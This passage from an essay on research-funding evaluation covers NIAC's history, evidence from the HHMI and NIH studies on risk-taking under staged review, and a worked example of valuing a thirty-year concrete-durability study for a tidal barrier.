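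The programme's history shows how hard it is to evaluate such work. NASA closed its predecessor, the NASA Institute for Advanced Concepts, in 2007 after nine years, when the agency was concentrating on a return to the Moon. Many of the institute's concepts, however good, could not have flown by then. Congress then had NASA commission an outside review from the National Research Council. The 2009 review strongly supported the institute's vision and methods and recommended bringing it back, and NASA largely followed the advice. But the reviewers were also giving an expert opinion, because they could only judge how promising the studies looked.

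Turner, Nelson and colleagues give examples of NIAC research that was used. A first-stage study in 2011 explored sending very small satellites to other planets, and in 2018 two such satellites flew to Mars and relayed a lander's signals to Earth during its descent. The designer of *Ingenuity*, the helicopter that flew 72 times on Mars, had the idea after hearing a talk on a tiny rotorcraft that the old institute had funded. *Ingenuity* itself was never a NIAC concept, and no milestone in the rotorcraft study could have measured this benefit.

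The people who run the programme chose these successes, which are not compared with the proposals they turned down. The satellites also flew much earlier than NIAC expected of its concepts, so they are weak evidence of how well it judges ideas that take decades. The old institute rejected more than 1,100 proposals, and someone could find out how many of those ideas succeeded without its money. If nearly as many succeeded as among the ideas it funded, its support made little difference.

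### Do regular reviews make researchers play safe?

A researcher who must show results within three years has a good reason to choose work that produces them in that time. Staged funding could therefore push a long-term agenda towards short-term outputs, even if nobody intends it to.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if it didn't produce strong evidence in time. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

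Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and test whether it is typical. They compared 69 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, with 348 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH grants. HHMI appoints people for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. Those it does not renew get two more years of funding. An NIH grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project with defined results.

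After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This suggests that they were taking more risks, and weakens the argument that HHMI simply picks people who were going to succeed anyway.

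The two groups did about equally well for the first three years after the appointment. HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. Anyone who evaluated the scheme at the end of a typical three-year grant would have concluded it made no difference.

HHMI's first review suits research with delayed results. It removed about 16% of scientists, and their achievements did little to predict who stayed. The scientists said they mainly had to show reviewers that they had started new projects with uncertain payoffs. The second review removed 28% of those who remained, and by then achievements mattered.

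The HHMI scheme combines long terms, freedom, detailed advice, prestige and more money, so it is hard to tell which of these made the difference. Its scientists published no more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. They were also an exceptional group, so the same terms might do less for ordinary researchers. The study measures success by citations over about a decade, so it can't show that HHMI is better at funding work that takes forty years.

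In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of a grant's length by asking professors across the United States how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different sizes and durations. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks, and made both groups less concerned with speed. Realistic changes of 15–30% in grant design moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up about $50,000 of a grant for an extra year, which suggests that most don't see the length of a single grant as their main constraint.

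People may behave differently with a real grant than with an imaginary one. Real grants in America rarely last longer than six years, so few of the professors had experienced anything like HHMI's terms. Evidence from Europe also complicates the finding about tenure. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study of the European Research Council, which found that winning a grant made early-career researchers more likely to take risks but had no such effect on senior ones. One finding is about the length of a grant and the other is about getting one at all, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a funder can't assume more time will produce bolder work from everyone.

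The strongest evidence that reviews discourage risk comes from renewals. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how extreme the results were, for better or worse, and how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. The NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants between 9.5% and 24.4% less often than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. But novel work was more likely to be renewed, so reviewers seem to like new ideas as long as they produce steady results.

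Some of this penalty may be sensible, since many risky projects deserve to end. But Azoulay and Greenblatt found that, among renewed grants, later patents cited papers from the risky ones more often than papers from the safer ones. If reviewers had set the right standard for both groups, the risky grants that barely won renewal should have been about as useful as the safe ones that barely did. Comparing averages can't test this precisely, but the pattern is a reason to think the bar for risky work is too high.

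The economic theory behind the HHMI study conflicts with the simple option calculation. Gustavo Manso showed that a funder can encourage exploration by promising not to drop someone after early failure, even if dropping them would look best at the time. In the option calculation, all of the gain comes from stopping. They differ because the calculation treats the project as fixed, whereas researchers who expect an early test may choose a safer one.

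A funder can be patient with researchers while being strict about their projects. HHMI, for example, lets scientists abandon a failing approach without losing their support. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) argues that funding systems should make it easy to drop fruitless ideas quickly. HHMI's policy helps with this, because a researcher whose salary depends on one agenda has a strong reason to keep defending it.

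A funder can also make the first stage longer. In the example above, a first stage that costs 10 and gives the right sign 80% of the time has an expected gain of 9.2. If the funder instead spends 30 of the 100 before deciding, and the extra time raises the accuracy to 95%, the expected gain is slightly higher, at 10.9. If accuracy rose only to 90%, the gain would be 5.8 and the shorter stage would be better.

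### Six questions for an evaluator

The value formula in the earlier section on partial results shows which quantities matter, but an evaluator has to get them from people. Six questions cover most of what is needed:

1. When will the need arise, and how early or late could it come?
2. Who would use the first result, and what would they do with it?
3. What would the work be worth if it stopped halfway, or if the need never arose?
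4. Who else would do it, and by when?
5. What would be lost by starting ten years later?
6. Which findings would be grounds for stopping, and who will decide?

Suppose a city plans to build a tidal barrier from a new low-carbon concrete. Researchers ask for $10 million over thirty years to learn how the concrete decays in seawater and how to repair it. They would spend about $0.7 million on test blocks that sit in the harbour for 25 years, and the rest on repair methods.

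The city expects to need major repairs around 2070, or by 2055 if the concrete decays quickly. But the engineers who choose the material in 2032 could already use the first results. They tell the evaluator that they would reject the concrete if the blocks had cracked by then, so the research has a first user and a date that were missing from the proposal. If the city never builds the barrier, harbour owners could still use the measurements, though a half-finished repair method would help nobody.

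The manufacturer tests the concrete for strength but not for how well it lasts over decades in the sea. The evaluator estimates a 50% chance that nobody else will have 25-year-old samples. Bridge engineers in several countries, however, also need repair methods and will probably solve most of that problem before 2070. Each year's delay in sinking the blocks delays the final measurements by a year, but work on repairs can wait until the blocks show what kind of damage to expect.

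Suppose there is a 15% chance that the concrete decays badly, and that a warning based on the blocks would then save the city $40 million. Multiplying by the 50% chance that nobody else would give the warning makes the expected saving $3 million. It would come in about 26 years, so at a 3% discount rate it is worth about $1.4 million today, twice the cost of the blocks. This estimate excludes any benefit from the early results in 2032.

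The evaluator therefore recommends paying for the blocks and turning down the repair research for now. The city's engineers and an independent specialist will review the blocks in 2032 and again in 2037. They will stop the project if the city has chosen another material and no harbour owner wants the results. They will consider paying for repair research only if the blocks are decaying faster than ordinary concrete and nobody else is working on that kind of damage.
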